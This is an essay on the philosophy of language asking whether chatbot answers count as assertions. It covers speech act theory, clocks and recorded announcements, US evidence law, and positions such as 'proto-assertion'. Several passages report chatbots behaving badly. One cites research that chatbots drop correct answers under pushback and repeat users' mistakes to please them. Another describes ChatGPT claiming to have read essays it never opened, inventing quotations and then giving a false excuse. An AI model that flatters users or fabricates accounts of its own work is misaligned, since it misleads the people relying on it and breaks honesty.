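# Whether Language Model Outputs Count as Assertions

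## What an assertion is, and what happens when a chatbot answers

An assertion is the act of claiming that something is the case, and philosophers of language disagree about whether the sentences that chatbots produce are assertions. Suppose a visitor asks the chatbot on a museum's website about opening hours, and it answers "The museum is open on Mondays" when the museum is in fact closed on Mondays. A second visitor gets the same answer from a general-purpose assistant, a chatbot that a technology company offers to the public for almost any task and that has no connection to the museum. If a clerk at the ticket desk had told them the wrong day, nobody would doubt that the clerk had made a false claim, and many people would say that the museum had made it too. It's unclear whether either chatbot's answer is a claim and, if so, whose claim it is.

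### Content and force

Asserting, like asking, promising, ordering and resigning, is something people do in saying words. Philosophers call these speech acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Speech Acts* defines them as acts that one can perform by "speaker meaning" that one is doing so, a notion that comes from the philosopher Paul Grice. Someone who glances at her watch just to learn the time doesn't mean anything by it, but she does if she glances at it so that her companion will see that they ought to leave. Promising is a speech act under this definition, but convincing is not, because nobody can convince another person just by meaning to. Since the definition requires someone who means something, anyone who doubts that a chatbot means anything already has a reason to deny that it performs speech acts.

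The content of "The museum is open on Mondays" is the proposition that the museum is open on Mondays, which is either true or false. The force is what a speaker does with that proposition. A clerk who tells a visitor "The museum is open on Mondays" asserts it. A visitor who says "Is the museum open on Mondays?" asks about it. A journalist who reports that an old brochure contained the sentence quotes it without taking a stand on the hours. An actor playing a clerk may say the line just as confidently, but the audience has no grounds for complaint if the museum is closed on Monday. Only the clerk puts the proposition forward with assertoric force, the force of a claim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion* quotes the American philosopher C. S. Peirce making the same distinction: people can affirm a proposition, deny it, doubt it or put it as a question, and it "does not thereby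 become a different proposition".

The words of an utterance don't determine its force. Gottlob Frege, the logician from whom the idea of assertoric force comes, pointed to conditionals. A person who says "If the museum is open on Mondays, we can go tomorrow" utters the words "the museum is open on Mondays" without asserting that it is. Another stock case is the sound engineer in a windowless room who says "It's raining" to test a microphone. She asserts nothing, even if it happens to be raining and what she says is true. Donald Davidson argued that even a special sign for assertion would not help, since actors and jokers would use it too.

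So a well-formed declarative sentence on a screen doesn't show that anyone has claimed anything, even if the visitor believed it. J. L. Austin, who founded the general theory of speech acts, separated what a speaker does *in* saying something, such as warning, from what she brings about *by* saying it, such as frightening the hearer. A passer-by who overhears the actor rehearsing might come to believe something about Monday hours, though the actor would have asserted nothing.

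Chatbots produce questions, warnings, quotations and fiction as well as plain statements. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find it natural to describe switching between these as a change of force. They observe that people worry much more about a falsehood in a factual answer than about one in a short story that the user asked for. This is some evidence that users treat the two differently, but it doesn't establish that the outputs differ in force. An audience also treats an actor's lines differently when his character is lying, though the actor isn't asserting any of them.

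### What makes an utterance a claim

Defining an assertion as an utterance with assertoric force leaves assertoric force unexplained. Most explanations belong to one of four families, and each raises a different question about the museum's chatbot.

In *Knowing and asserting*, Timothy Williamson (1996) compares assertion with a game such as chess, which would not exist without its rules. He grants that it is "by no means obvious" that assertion has rules of this kind, but suggests that it is defined by a single rule, that one must assert a proposition *p* only if *p* has a certain property. He takes that property to be that the speaker knows *p*, while his rivals prefer truth, belief or justification. An assertion is subject to the rule even if the speaker breaks it, so a clerk who guesses at the Monday hours has still asserted something, though without the authority to do so. In a passage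 quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, Williamson compares this to giving a command without the authority to command. To assert something, a chatbot would have to be the kind of thing to which the rule applies, just as the rules of chess apply to a player who moves a bishop but not to a gust of wind that does.

Robert Brandom's *Asserting* (a 1983 article, reprinted in 2019) is the classic source for an account of assertion that focuses on its consequences for speaker and hearer. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the account, an asserter commits herself to defending her claim against legitimate challenges and authorises her hearers to claim whatever follows from it. If a visitor objects that the sign on the door gives different hours, the clerk owes him a reason or a retraction. Until then the visitor may tell his friends that they can see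 the collection on Monday, and if they press him he can refer them back to the clerk.

Marsili (2024) warns that the many writers who appeal to commitment don't all mean the same thing by it. For Peirce, an asserter becomes liable to penalties if the claim turns out false. For Brandom, she undertakes to behave in certain ways in the rest of the conversation. A human clerk's assertion usually involves both kinds of commitment, but a chatbot's answer could involve only the second. Many chatbots will produce a defence or a correction when a user objects, whether or not anything in the system is open to blame.

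In a conversation the parties take a good deal for granted, and Robert Stalnaker's theory starts there. He calls the propositions that they mutually accept for the purposes of the conversation their common ground. Stalnaker, in *Assertion Revisited*, looks back on his 1978 paper on the subject and describes an assertion as a proposal to exclude some of the possibilities that the context leaves open, namely those in which the asserted proposition is false. Suppose two friends are planning a trip and don't know whether the museum opens on Mondays or whether it charges for entry. That leaves four possibilities:

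- open and free
- open and charging
- closed and free
- closed and charging

Suppose one friend tells another that the museum is open on Mondays. On Stalnaker's theory, if the other doesn't object, they both rule out the possibility that it is closed and plan accordingly. They needn't believe what they have accepted, so "Let's assume it's open" would have had the same effect. For this reason the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Stalnaker has described something assertions do without saying what distinguishes them from assumptions and conjectures. A chatbot may be unable to accept anything, so it is unclear whether it and a user can have common ground, which consists of what both parties accept.

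The idea that to assert is to express a belief goes back at least to Kant. Its best-known modern descendant is Grice's 1957 analysis of meaning, which later writers turned into a definition of assertion. On that definition, the clerk asserts that the museum is open on Mondays if she intends three things: that the visitor come to believe it, that he recognise this intention, and that he believe it partly because of that recognition. The last condition distinguishes telling someone the hours from leaving a timetable where he will find it. John Searle objected that a speaker needn't be trying to convince anybody. A witness may repeat her statement to a court that she knows will never believe her. Searle required only that the speaker intend the hearer to recognise that her utterance counts as an undertaking that things are as she says. This brings him close to Brandom, and Marsili lists him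 among the commitment theorists, so the boundaries between the families of theories are not sharp.

Liars are a problem for this family of accounts, since they assert what they don't believe. The usual repair is to say that the liar intends her words to give the hearer a reason to think she has the belief. Either way, the speaker needs attitudes of her own and some grasp of her hearer's mind, which makes this the hardest of the four accounts for a chatbot to satisfy. It may be too hard for people as well, since Williams and Bayne mention evidence that adults in ordinary conversation often rely on much cruder ways of keeping track of each other.

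Herman Cappelen doubts that there is a single act for all these theories to describe. On his "No-Assertion" view, people say things by uttering declarative sentences, and the norms, commitments, causes and effects of what they say vary from one setting to another. No fixed set of these distinguishes assertions from other sayings, and philosophers largely invented the category. If Cappelen is right, "Did the chatbot assert that the museum is open?" has no deep answer, but one could still ask whether the chatbot said so and what anyone owes the visitor. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, find it natural to describe a bank's credit-scoring system as *saying* that an applicant has a low score. That seems to be how people talk, though they also talk of what a thermometer says.

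### How the answer comes about

Applying any of these theories to the museum sentence requires some facts about how the sentence was produced. A modern chatbot runs on a large language model, which is a kind of neural network, made of many simple computing units joined by connections with adjustable weights. Cappelen and Dever use their credit scorer to explain how such networks are trained. The program receives a person's records and outputs a number. It then gets an error score, which is high if the number is far from the one a human assessor gave. The program makes small changes to its weights that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over millions of old cases.

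A language model learns in broadly the same way from a different exercise. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer (the company that trains the model) runs it over an enormous body of text, which software has cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and its error is large if it gave the actual next token a low probability. The error at token *t* is −log *p*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>t−1</sub>), where the terms after the bar are the earlier tokens. The text, rather than a human assessor, supplies the right answer, which is only the token that came next. If most of the museums in the training text open on Mondays, the model will tend to give "open on Mondays" a high probability for a museum it has little text about.

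A model that has only been pretrained continues text. It may well follow a question about opening hours with more questions, as an FAQ page would. To get answers, developers fine-tune the model. People write sample replies, or compare two replies and mark the better one. Other models, or programs that can check a result, supply far more ratings. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the kinds of replies that score well more likely.

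This stage matters to the philosophical dispute. Williams and Bayne report the suggestion that the outputs of a merely pretrained model may have no function beyond being statistically probable, whereas the right kind of fine-tuning can give a model the function of producing true or informative sentences. But raters can reward only what they can judge, and probably no rater looked up this museum's Monday hours.

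The museum typically does none of this training. It is a deployer, an organisation that offers a model to users for its own purposes, and it steers the model mostly by adding text. The chatbot's software places standing instructions before the visitor's question, and the visitor normally doesn't see them. They might tell the model to answer on the museum's behalf, keep a friendly tone and decline unrelated questions. The software may also search the museum's web pages and copy the passages it finds into the input. The model then processes the instructions, passages and question as one sequence of tokens.

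The false sentence can therefore arise in different ways. The museum may have stopped opening on Mondays without updating its page, which the model then reproduced accurately. Or the search may have found nothing, and the model guessed from what is usual for museums. The visitor sees the same words either way, but only in the first case did a member of staff ever write that the museum opens on Mondays. The general-purpose assistant has no instructions from any museum. Its developer is usually also its deployer and has probably never taken a view on this museum's hours, although the assistant may have retrieved a page or two from a web search.

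The last step is sampling. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The software adds that token to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. Suppose that after the words "The museum is" the model gives "open" a probability of 0.7 and "closed" a probability of 0.3. About three in ten visitors would then see a sentence that begins "The museum is closed" and the rest would see one that begins "The museum is open", even though the model, instructions and documents are the same. Usually no employee of the museum or the developer reads the sentence before the visitor does.

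Philosophers disagree about who, if anyone, claimed that the museum is open. Some hold that the chatbot did, either fully or, as Williams and Bayne argue, partially, like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks about her day. Others hold that a company made the claim through the chatbot, much as a firm makes statements through a spokesperson. On this view, the museum made the claim in the website case, but it is less obvious who made it in the case of the general-purpose assistant. Still others hold that nobody claimed anything, and that the visitors acted on a sentence that only looked like someone's claim.

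## Whether clocks, signs and recorded announcements assert

Long before museums had chatbots, they announced their opening hours with painted boards, recorded telephone messages and simple software. These devices are useful for testing theories of assertion because nobody disputes how they work. They differ in how much of the message a person decided in advance.

### Signs and recordings

A printed sign is the easy case. If a board by a museum's door reads "Open on Mondays", the museum is claiming that it opens on Mondays. A staff member chose the sentence in advance, and the board only displays it. If the hours change and nobody takes the board down, visitors can fairly complain to the museum, but not to the sign painter.

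The recording "Please mind the gap", which plays on station platforms, is a warning rather than an assertion. A person chose its wording in advance, and the equipment controls only when it plays. The railway is warning the passengers, while the actor who recorded the words may have died years ago or may never have seen the platform. So even without a computer, one party can produce the words while another performs the speech act.

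The answering machine raises a well-known puzzle. A woman records the message "I am not here now" while sitting next to her telephone. On David Kaplan's standard account, "I" refers to the speaker, "here" to the place of the utterance and "now" to its time. A speaker is always at the place where she is speaking, so the sentence should be false whenever anyone utters it. Yet someone who calls the next day, while the woman is at work, learns something true from the message.

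Alan Sidelle's solution is that someone who records an answering machine message asserts nothing when she records it. She makes an assertion each time the machine answers a call, so "now" refers to the time of the call. Stefano Predelli argued that what "now" refers to depends more on the speaker's intentions than on when someone gets the message. Suppose a man leaves a note with the same words for his wife, whom he expects at six, and she comes home at ten. On Predelli's view, "now" in the note refers to six o'clock.

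On either solution, the woman makes a claim about a time when she may be asleep or abroad, to a caller she knows nothing about. If she is at home and letting the machine answer, she has misled the caller. An asserter therefore needn't be present, or even awake, when her sentence reaches its audience. This answers the objection that a company can't assert things through its chatbot because no employee is there when the answer appears. One could still object that no employee chose the chatbot's words, whereas the woman chose every word of her message.

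### Clocks, thermometers and programs

Nobody chooses a clock's particular reading. A manufacturer designed the dial and somebody set the hands, but the mechanism determines what the clock shows at any moment. People do take responsibility for clocks in a general way. *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) describes how the International Bureau of Weights and Measures produces standard time from several atomic clocks, each of which ticks at a slightly different pace. Its staff use a weighted average of the clocks and recalibrate any that drift too far. Still, if the clock in a museum's foyer has stopped at ten past three, it would be odd to say the museum is claiming that it is ten past three.

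A thermometer's reading likewise depends on the temperature at the time, and nobody seems to assert it. Freiman and Miller discuss an objection from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg that explains why. A father, Sam, takes his daughter's temperature, and the thermometer shows 38.2°C. Its makers may have vouched for its general reliability, but they haven't vouched for this reading, and only Sam is responsible for relying on it. By contrast, when Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she personally vouches for that particular fact.

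Freiman and Miller reply with a story about a constable on patrol who wants to know how his wife, Betty, is. He asks a paperboy, who asks a woman hanging out laundry, who shouts to a neighbour, who shouts to Betty. Betty's answer, that she's fine, comes back along the same chain. The people in between vouch only for having passed the message on correctly, so Freiman and Miller conclude that a lack of responsibility for the particular content doesn't separate instruments from people who testify. But Betty did vouch for the content. The story shows that a messenger need not vouch for the message, and leaves open whether there can be an assertion that nobody vouches for, as with the 38.2°C.

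Freiman and Miller also discuss Ernest Sosa, who thinks the difference between asserted and unasserted outputs matters little for knowledge. On his view, people learn from a speaker much as they learn from a GPS device, by relying on a source that reliably indicates the truth. Freiman and Miller object that people say many false things, and that instruments are reliable only because people calibrate and maintain them. Even if Sosa were right, it wouldn't follow that a GPS device asserts anything, because two sources can be equally good to learn from without both making assertions.

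A car's navigation system gives instructions such as "Turn left", but it also produces declarative sentences such as "You will arrive at 2:32". A programmer wrote that sentence with a blank for the time, which the system fills in during the journey using its map, the car's position and perhaps the traffic. Nobody at the company has considered whether this driver will arrive at 2:32, so it is hard to say whether the company has claimed that he will. Many drivers probably treat the arrival time much like a dashboard reading.

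A program that writes weather reports may also choose which facts to mention and how to phrase them. Given a table of forecast figures, it might print "Rain spreading from the west by evening." In a conventional program, people wrote the rules that turn figures into words, and with enough patience they could work out what it would print for any table. If a weather office publishes the report under its own name, it seems right to say that the office has forecast rain, even though no forecaster considered the sentence. The office has in effect agreed beforehand to stand behind whatever its rules produce. Of the devices discussed so far, this program is most like a company's chatbot.

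### The airport loudspeaker

So far it has been possible to find a person or an organisation behind each assertion, or else to deny that there was one. Freiman and Miller think that some machines assert, in a qualified sense. (They use "assertion" and "testimony" interchangeably, since all sides agree that anything able to testify is able to assert.)

Bernard Williams wrote in 1973 that a machine could assert only in an impoverished sense. He thought that asserting involves deciding to say something that may or may not match what one believes, and that a machine that prints the wrong thing has only broken down. Philip Nickel and Billy Wheeler agree that a machine must be capable of insincerity in order to assert, but they think some machines are capable of it. An engineer told Freiman and Miller that when a call centre's recording announces "your call is third in line", the designers may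 have picked the number to keep callers from hanging up.

Freiman and Miller find the insincerity requirement too strict, because it excludes the plain, scripted announcements at an airport. If an employee announces a gate change over the loudspeaker, she asserts that the gate has changed. They question why the same words over the same loudspeaker should not be an assertion when a computer produces them. The announcement has the same function in both cases, it sounds the same to the passengers, and the same explanation accounts for how they learn about the gate.

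Their name for what the computer produces is quasi-testimony, or quasi-assertion. A machine's output qualifies if it meets two conditions:

- It is linguistic, and people designed the machine to produce it in a way that is enough like human testimony in how the audience experiences it.
- It conforms to an epistemic norm that derives from, or closely resembles, the norm for human testimony in the same setting.

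The date printed on a photograph can count as an assertion, because people read it as a statement of when someone took the picture. The photograph itself doesn't count as one, and neither does the trace from a heart monitor.

Freiman and Miller used "quasi" because they still saw important differences between people and machines. Machines didn't joke or play with words. They followed scripts and couldn't move to a subject they weren't programmed for. They made mistakes no person would make, such as charging a driver $81 billion for a tank of petrol. And human testimony comes from someone with moral worth. Freiman and Miller presented these as facts about current technology, and accepted that they might have to rethink the notion for later machines.

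Sameness of function isn't enough to support the loudspeaker argument. Freiman and Miller themselves discuss an example from the sociologist Bruno Latour, who pointed out that speed bumps slow traffic just as police officers do. But a speed bump doesn't order anyone to slow down. The similar sound of the two announcements doesn't help much either, since a technician testing the loudspeaker could say the same words without asserting them. The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that passengers gain knowledge in the same way from the employee and from the computer.

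Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, rejects that claim, at least for language models. He argues that in the standard case a speaker passes on knowledge by cooperating with her hearer, which requires being disposed to consider what the hearer is trying to find out and to act accordingly. Without cooperation, knowledge gets across in a fundamentally different way. He suggests that language models may be like reliable clocks, which are "indicators" that people can learn from rather than "informants" who tell them things. If he is right, the airport computer is presumably an indicator too. A scripted announcement system couldn't answer a passenger who asked whether the flight was late. A bored employee reading gate numbers off a screen could, even though she may not seem to be cooperating in any richer sense than the system is.

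Another reply accepts that the passengers learn in the same way from both announcements. Elizabeth Fricker, whom Freiman and Miller quote, observes that passengers who discover that the voice is artificial don't lose their reason for believing the announcement. For her, it matters that the announcement relays what is known, whether or not the speaker knows it. Ordinarily, somebody at the airline has assigned the gate, and the employee and the computer both pass that decision on. The airline could then be the asserter both times, speaking through the employee as through a spokesperson, and through the computer when no employee is on duty. This explains everything the two announcements have in common. So the loudspeaker argument gives good reason to think that *someone* asserts when the computer makes the announcement, but much less reason to think that the computer does.

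### What US courts count as a statement

Lawyers have had to settle a practical version of the question for hearsay, which is a statement from outside the courtroom that a party offers as proof of what it asserts. US courts generally exclude hearsay, partly because the other side can't cross-examine a speaker who isn't there. Rule 801 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines a statement as a *person's* speech, writing or conduct that the person intended as an assertion. A clerk's statement about the museum's Monday hours can therefore be hearsay, but a thermometer reading can't.

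A federal appeals court applied this definition to software in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). The defendant, charged with illegally re-entering the United States, said border agents had arrested him on the Mexican side. The prosecution produced a Google Earth satellite image with a digital tack at the coordinates an agent had recorded during the arrest. The court held that the image alone, like a photograph, made no assertion, but that the labelled tack asserted something about the location. Because the program had placed the tack automatically, the assertion wasn't a person's and the hearsay rule didn't apply. If someone had placed and labelled the tack by hand, it would have been hearsay.

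The judges were thus prepared to say that a program makes assertions, which many philosophers would not accept. But their ruling required only that no person had made the assertion in question. They left worries about malfunction and tampering to the separate rules on authenticating evidence.

Newer systems have made this arrangement look incomplete. *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026) reproduces the abstract of an article by the law professor Jeffrey Bellin. Bellin points out that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the culprit. If a neighbour had told the officer the same thing, the hearsay rule would generally exclude it. Bellin proposes extending the definition of hearsay to AI statements and using the existing hearsay framework to decide which of them to admit.

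The federal judiciary's rule-makers instead proposed Rule 707, which would apply the reliability standards for expert testimony to machine output that a party offers without an expert. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the hearsay rule probably doesn't apply, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. The committee considers a system's output closer to an expert's opinion and worries that its errors will be hidden in the program.

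The committee published a first draft for comment in August 2025. The draft covered "machine-generated" evidence but exempted simple scientific instruments such as thermometers and scales, according to the National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reported that critics widely considered the exemption vague and unnecessary. The Justice Department opposed the whole rule. In May 2026 the committee redrafted it to cover "artificial intelligence" instead and dropped the exemption for instruments. The new text would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. The committee delayed a new round of public comment on the redraft so that outside experts could examine it first.

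*Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (Baker Botts, 2026) reports that panelists at the resulting October meeting struggled to distinguish AI-generated conclusions from ordinary uses of software. On 3 November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project. Rule 707 remains a draft and may never become law.

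None of this settles what an assertion is. The drafters of Rule 801 could limit the rule to persons because they were deciding which evidence a jury should hear. If the rule-makers adopted Bellin's definition, courts would treat chatbot outputs differently, but the chatbots themselves would not change.

### Sentences that nobody wrote

Part of Freiman and Miller's description of machines no longer fits chatbots, which make jokes and change the subject on request, and whose answers nobody scripts. Chatbots also fit the definition of quasi-testimony less well than the airport computer does, because the definition requires people to have designed the machine to produce the output in question. A developer designs a chatbot to answer questions, and may well train it to answer truthfully, but has normally never thought of the particular answer a user gets.

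We can trace the sentences that older devices produce to someone's choice of words, even when nobody was watching the device. The museum's staff chose the sentence on the board, a programmer wrote the navigation system's phrase with its blank, and the weather program's programmers wrote the rules that turn figures into prose. A chatbot that copies "The museum is open on Mondays" from the museum's page is somewhat like the board. When the chatbot guesses, nobody has written either that sentence about this museum or a rule connecting the museum's actual hours to those words, and usually nobody checks the answer before the visitor reads it.

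## The case that chatbots themselves assert, fully or in part

When a chatbot guesses that the museum is open on Mondays, no person chose the sentence, but the chatbot itself might be asserting it. Williams and Bayne call this view the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion, which holds that chatbots can assert and that at least some of what current ones produce is assertion. They don't fully accept the thesis, but they think it should be taken seriously because of what chatbots are for, how chatbots switch between kinds of talk, and how chatbots respond to challenges.

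### What chatbots do that clocks don't

People use chatbots as they do only because the answers are informative often enough. Williams and Bayne argue that this helps explain why chatbots continue to exist, so informing people is arguably part of their function. Many philosophers hold that assertions aim at truth or present something as true, which would fit a system whose function includes informing people. Stone and Stojnić's *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) gives the example of the journalist Ezra Klein, who asked OpenAI's GPT-5 to find a camp for his children on two odd days. It listed almost a dozen real camps, and he enrolled his children in one.

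However, training rewards answers that people like, which aren't always true. Stone and Stojnić cite research by Sharma and colleagues (2024), who found that chatbots frequently abandon correct answers when users challenge them and often repeat users' misconceptions. Human raters often prefer a convincing reply that supports their mistake. If the function of a chatbot's answers is whatever training selected them for, that function may partly be to please people. This weakens the argument from function, but it doesn't refute the thesis, because someone who praises a friend's awful haircut to please her has still asserted that it looks good.

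Chatbots switch between answering questions, giving warnings and writing fiction. Williams and Bayne think researchers implicitly treat these as different speech acts when they worry about "hallucinations", falsehoods a chatbot presents as facts, but not about falsehoods in a story a user requested.

Stone and Stojnić's view suggests a simpler explanation of complaints about hallucination. They argue that a proper theory of human language, based on social conventions, gives a chatbot's sentences their ordinary meanings. The dominant theories instead tie meaning to speakers' intentions, which suggests that the sentences mean nothing. If Stone and Stojnić are right, the sentences can be true or false even if the chatbot performs no speech act, and a false sentence would be enough to prompt a complaint. But a sentence in a story may be just as false, so falsehood alone can't explain why people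 complain only about false answers to factual questions. The explanation could still be that the user wanted a fact in one case and entertainment in the other, whether or not the chatbot asserted anything.

The third consideration is how chatbots behave after they answer. We expect adults who assert something to defend it against reasonable challenges, explain their reasons, avoid contradicting it a moment later, and retract it if it proves unsupported. Williams and Bayne find that advanced chatbots do all this to an impressive degree, while clocks and recorded messages don't do it at all. They infer that the case for chatbots is much stronger than the case for simpler machines, but not that chatbots must be speakers.

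A conversation that the writer Amanda Guinzburg published in June 2025, and that Stone and Stojnić discuss, shows how far this behaviour goes. She had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it said it was reading "every word" and cited lines that had supposedly stuck with it. She replied that she hadn't written those lines. Eventually it withdrew the claim and said that it could usually read articles on Medium but had failed to open one on Substack. In fact, it hadn't read the Medium articles either.

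ChatGPT defended, explained and retracted its claim, but it invented the defence and its explanation was false. This doesn't show that ChatGPT wasn't asserting, since a person who lies and then makes up an excuse is still asserting things. But it does show that a chatbot can produce a defence unrelated to any evidence for the original claim, so such defences are weaker evidence that it is asserting than they first appear.

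Retractions often come with apologies, but the two are separate acts. According to *Chatbot apologies* (2025), apologising requires agency and social standing that a chatbot might lack even if it could assert.

Newer chatbots resemble asserters more closely in some respects. *Do LLMs Speak?* (Leighton 2026) describes systems that produce text resembling deliberation before they answer and that can retrieve their own statements from earlier conversations. A museum's chatbot with this ability could tell a returning visitor that the hours it gave last week were wrong.

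### Assertion as a way of sharing knowledge

The argument from function is strongest if function is what makes something an assertion. Kelp and Simion (2021), in *Sharing Knowledge*, argue that the function of assertion is to share knowledge. They mean an etiological function, which is an effect that explains why things of a certain kind still exist. Pumping blood is the etiological function of hearts because animals have hearts today as a result of earlier hearts pumping blood. Similarly, people presumably keep asserting things because their hearers often gain knowledge as a result. Kelp and Simion infer that a good assertion is one disposed to produce knowledge in hearers, and they use the same function to explain why people should assert only what they know.

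An utterance can have the function of sharing knowledge and fail to perform it, just as a heart that can't pump is still a heart. On this approach, the museum chatbot's answer could be an assertion, though a bad one because it's false. A correct guess would also have been a bad assertion, since visitors don't normally gain knowledge from guesses.

This approach also makes the chatbot's lack of a mind less of a problem. Almotahari points out that arguments from missing beliefs and intentions don't by themselves show that chatbots pass on knowledge in a different way from people. The attitudes behind a person's assertion may make no difference to how hearers learn from it. (His own objection is that chatbots don't cooperate with their hearers.)

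But Kelp and Simion's claim is about the function that assertions have. To conclude that chatbots assert, one must add that *anything* with that function is an assertion, which is much less plausible. Thermometers also exist to give people knowledge. Restricting the claim to sentences excludes thermometers but still counts a navigation system's "You will arrive at 2:32" as an assertion. A defender could accept that result. Others add a further condition. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn require an asserter to have outputs with a descriptive function and also to be open to sanction by those it talks to.

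### Theories made for human speakers

Philosophers developed their theories of assertion with people in mind, and that may have distorted the theories. In their 2021 book, Cappelen and Dever predict that current theories will prove "parochial" and "too anthropocentric". They recommend what they call anthropocentric abstraction, separating what matters about a phenomenon from features it has only because humans are the ones doing it. For example, the nested intentions Grice described might be a feature of how people make claims rather than a requirement for making one. Cappelen and Dever expect that some notion of asserting or saying will then fit machine-learning systems.

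Williams and Bayne reply that someone would have to build this more abstract theory and then show that it is better than existing theories by standards both sides accept. Cappelen and Dever attempted neither step. Williams and Bayne also doubt that existing theories are too human-centred, or that current chatbots will qualify as full asserters under the best theory.

They are right that a prediction about future theories isn't an argument that chatbots assert now. But they also cite evidence that Grice's conditions may be too demanding for ordinary adult conversation, which is a reason to loosen his theory unrelated to machines. It's unclear whether a theory loosened enough to fit people would also fit chatbots. For now, this approach doesn't settle whether the museum's chatbot asserted anything, and offers only an expectation that "the chatbot said it was open" will turn out to be literally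 true.

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, no longer wait for a revised theory. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands a question about the capital of France and answers that it's Paris. They then reason as follows:

- Anything that answers questions performs speech acts, which are actions.
- Anything that acts has intentions and goals.
- Anything that reliably gives correct answers on a topic knows things about it, and therefore has beliefs.

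They conclude that ChatGPT is a "full-blown linguistic and cognitive agent" that makes assertions. Their opponents often accept the same connections but reason in the opposite direction, concluding that chatbots perform no speech acts because they have no intentions. The dispute is then over whether we have better evidence that chatbots answer questions or that they lack intentions.

Cappelen and Dever trust the observations because they think people are extremely good at telling what has a mind. If pressed, they would put this reliability well over 99 percent, since hardly anyone thinks a refrigerator has a mind. They also discuss ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that used simple pattern-matching to turn users' remarks into questions. It fooled some people, but only briefly. A vice-president who didn't know he was typing to ELIZA called the exchange "ridiculous" after four of its sentences.

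Cappelen and Dever treat a chatbot's answers as evidence of a mind, without claiming that having a mind consists in giving such answers. They therefore don't think their argument is undermined by philosophers' imagined cases of mindless systems that behave just like people. Similarly, if we find Jones standing over a corpse with a knife, we suspect him even though he could be innocent. They don't think a chatbot's strange mistakes undermine their argument either, since children also make things up and refuse to defend what they say, and nobody doubts that children have minds.

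The weak point is the 99 percent record, which people built up when only other people could hold an open-ended conversation. Cappelen and Dever consider the related worry that we detect only something that usually accompanies a mind, such as being human. They reply that we readily attribute minds to fictional creatures with very unhuman bodies. But the cue might be fluent conversation, which developers trained chatbots to produce using enormous amounts of human writing. If so, talking to a chatbot for longer wouldn't expose the mistake, though it did with ELIZA. Our impression that a chatbot is telling us something is still some evidence that it is, but we can't judge how strong that evidence is from our record with people and refrigerators.

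If Cappelen and Dever are right, the museum's chatbot and the general-purpose assistant both told the visitor that the museum was open on Mondays, in the same sense that a misinformed clerk would have.

### The toddler at the zoo

Williams and Bayne think chatbots fall between full asserters and things that don't assert at all. They compare them to a toddler who has just learned to take a few hesitant steps, and is neither quite a walker nor simply a non-walker. They say the same about a toddler who answers "zoo!" when a parent asks what she did today. She seems to be doing something like what her older brother does when he says he went to the zoo, but she may have only a dim idea of what the word means, little sense of what her parent knows, and no concern for being seen as truthful.

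Each of these abilities develops gradually. A child who says "dino!" at a picture of a dinosaur may have a very confused idea of dinosaurs, but she can learn from a parent who says that another picture shows a rhinoceros. Williams and Bayne call a speaker at this stage a proto-asserter, who has only some of the features of assertion or has them to a limited extent. Proto-assertion is related to assertion as toddling is to walking, whereas Freiman and Miller's "quasi-assertion" is meant to be a kind of assertion.

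Williams and Bayne then treat the main objections to chatbot assertion as evidence that chatbots only partly have the relevant features. One objection is that chatbots don't understand their words because they have never seen or touched anything. Williams and Bayne reply that a blind person can partly understand the word "red" by knowing how it connects with other words, and that concepts such as addition depend little on the senses. Many chatbots also now process images and sound.

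Another objection is that chatbots lack beliefs and intentions. Williams and Bayne point to research suggesting that language models have somewhat belief-like internal states. For intentions, they cite Todd and colleagues (2023), who found internal states that correspond to tasks such as translating English into Spanish or naming a country's capital. The researchers could start or interrupt a task by altering the corresponding state, so these states may guide a model's output somewhat as intentions guide action. Chatbots may also be poor at tracking what people think, but so are children under three, and Williams and Bayne don't require that ability for proto-assertion.

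The remaining objection is that the norms of assertion don't apply to chatbots. Williams and Bayne think chatbots may be ahead of toddlers on this point, since chatbots largely behave as the norms require and often respond to correction. But they suspect that toddlers are closer to full assertion overall.

If having some of the features of an asserter is enough to make something a proto-asserter, the category might include far too much. Butlin and Viebahn imagine a thermometer with a button for reporting wrong readings, which recalibrates itself after enough complaints and so, in a way, responds to correction. Williams and Bayne answer that responding to correction is only one feature among many, and that the thermometer can't explain a reading, switch to asking questions or understand anything. They accept that it would look more like a proto-asserter if an engineer added the other features.

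A more basic objection is that assertion doesn't come in degrees. Green and Michel (2022), whom Williams and Bayne quote, say that promising, asserting, appointing and betting are "qualitative rather than quantitative notions", in the way that two people either have a bet or don't. Williams and Bayne respond that a child would then have to go from having no ability to assert to being a full asserter in a single moment, and they find gradual development more plausible.

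Both sides could be right, because Williams and Bayne are mainly grading an ability, while Green and Michel are discussing individual acts. A beginner may have a shaky grasp of chess, but each move she makes is still either legal or illegal. Similarly, a child with a shaky ability to assert might sometimes fully assert that she went to the zoo.

Whether an act can be partly an assertion depends on one's account of assertion. If an assertion gives the hearer a right to a defence or a retraction, as Brandom holds, it's hard to see what a partial assertion would give the hearer. Partial assertions make more sense if assertion is defined by its function or by the speaker's mental states.

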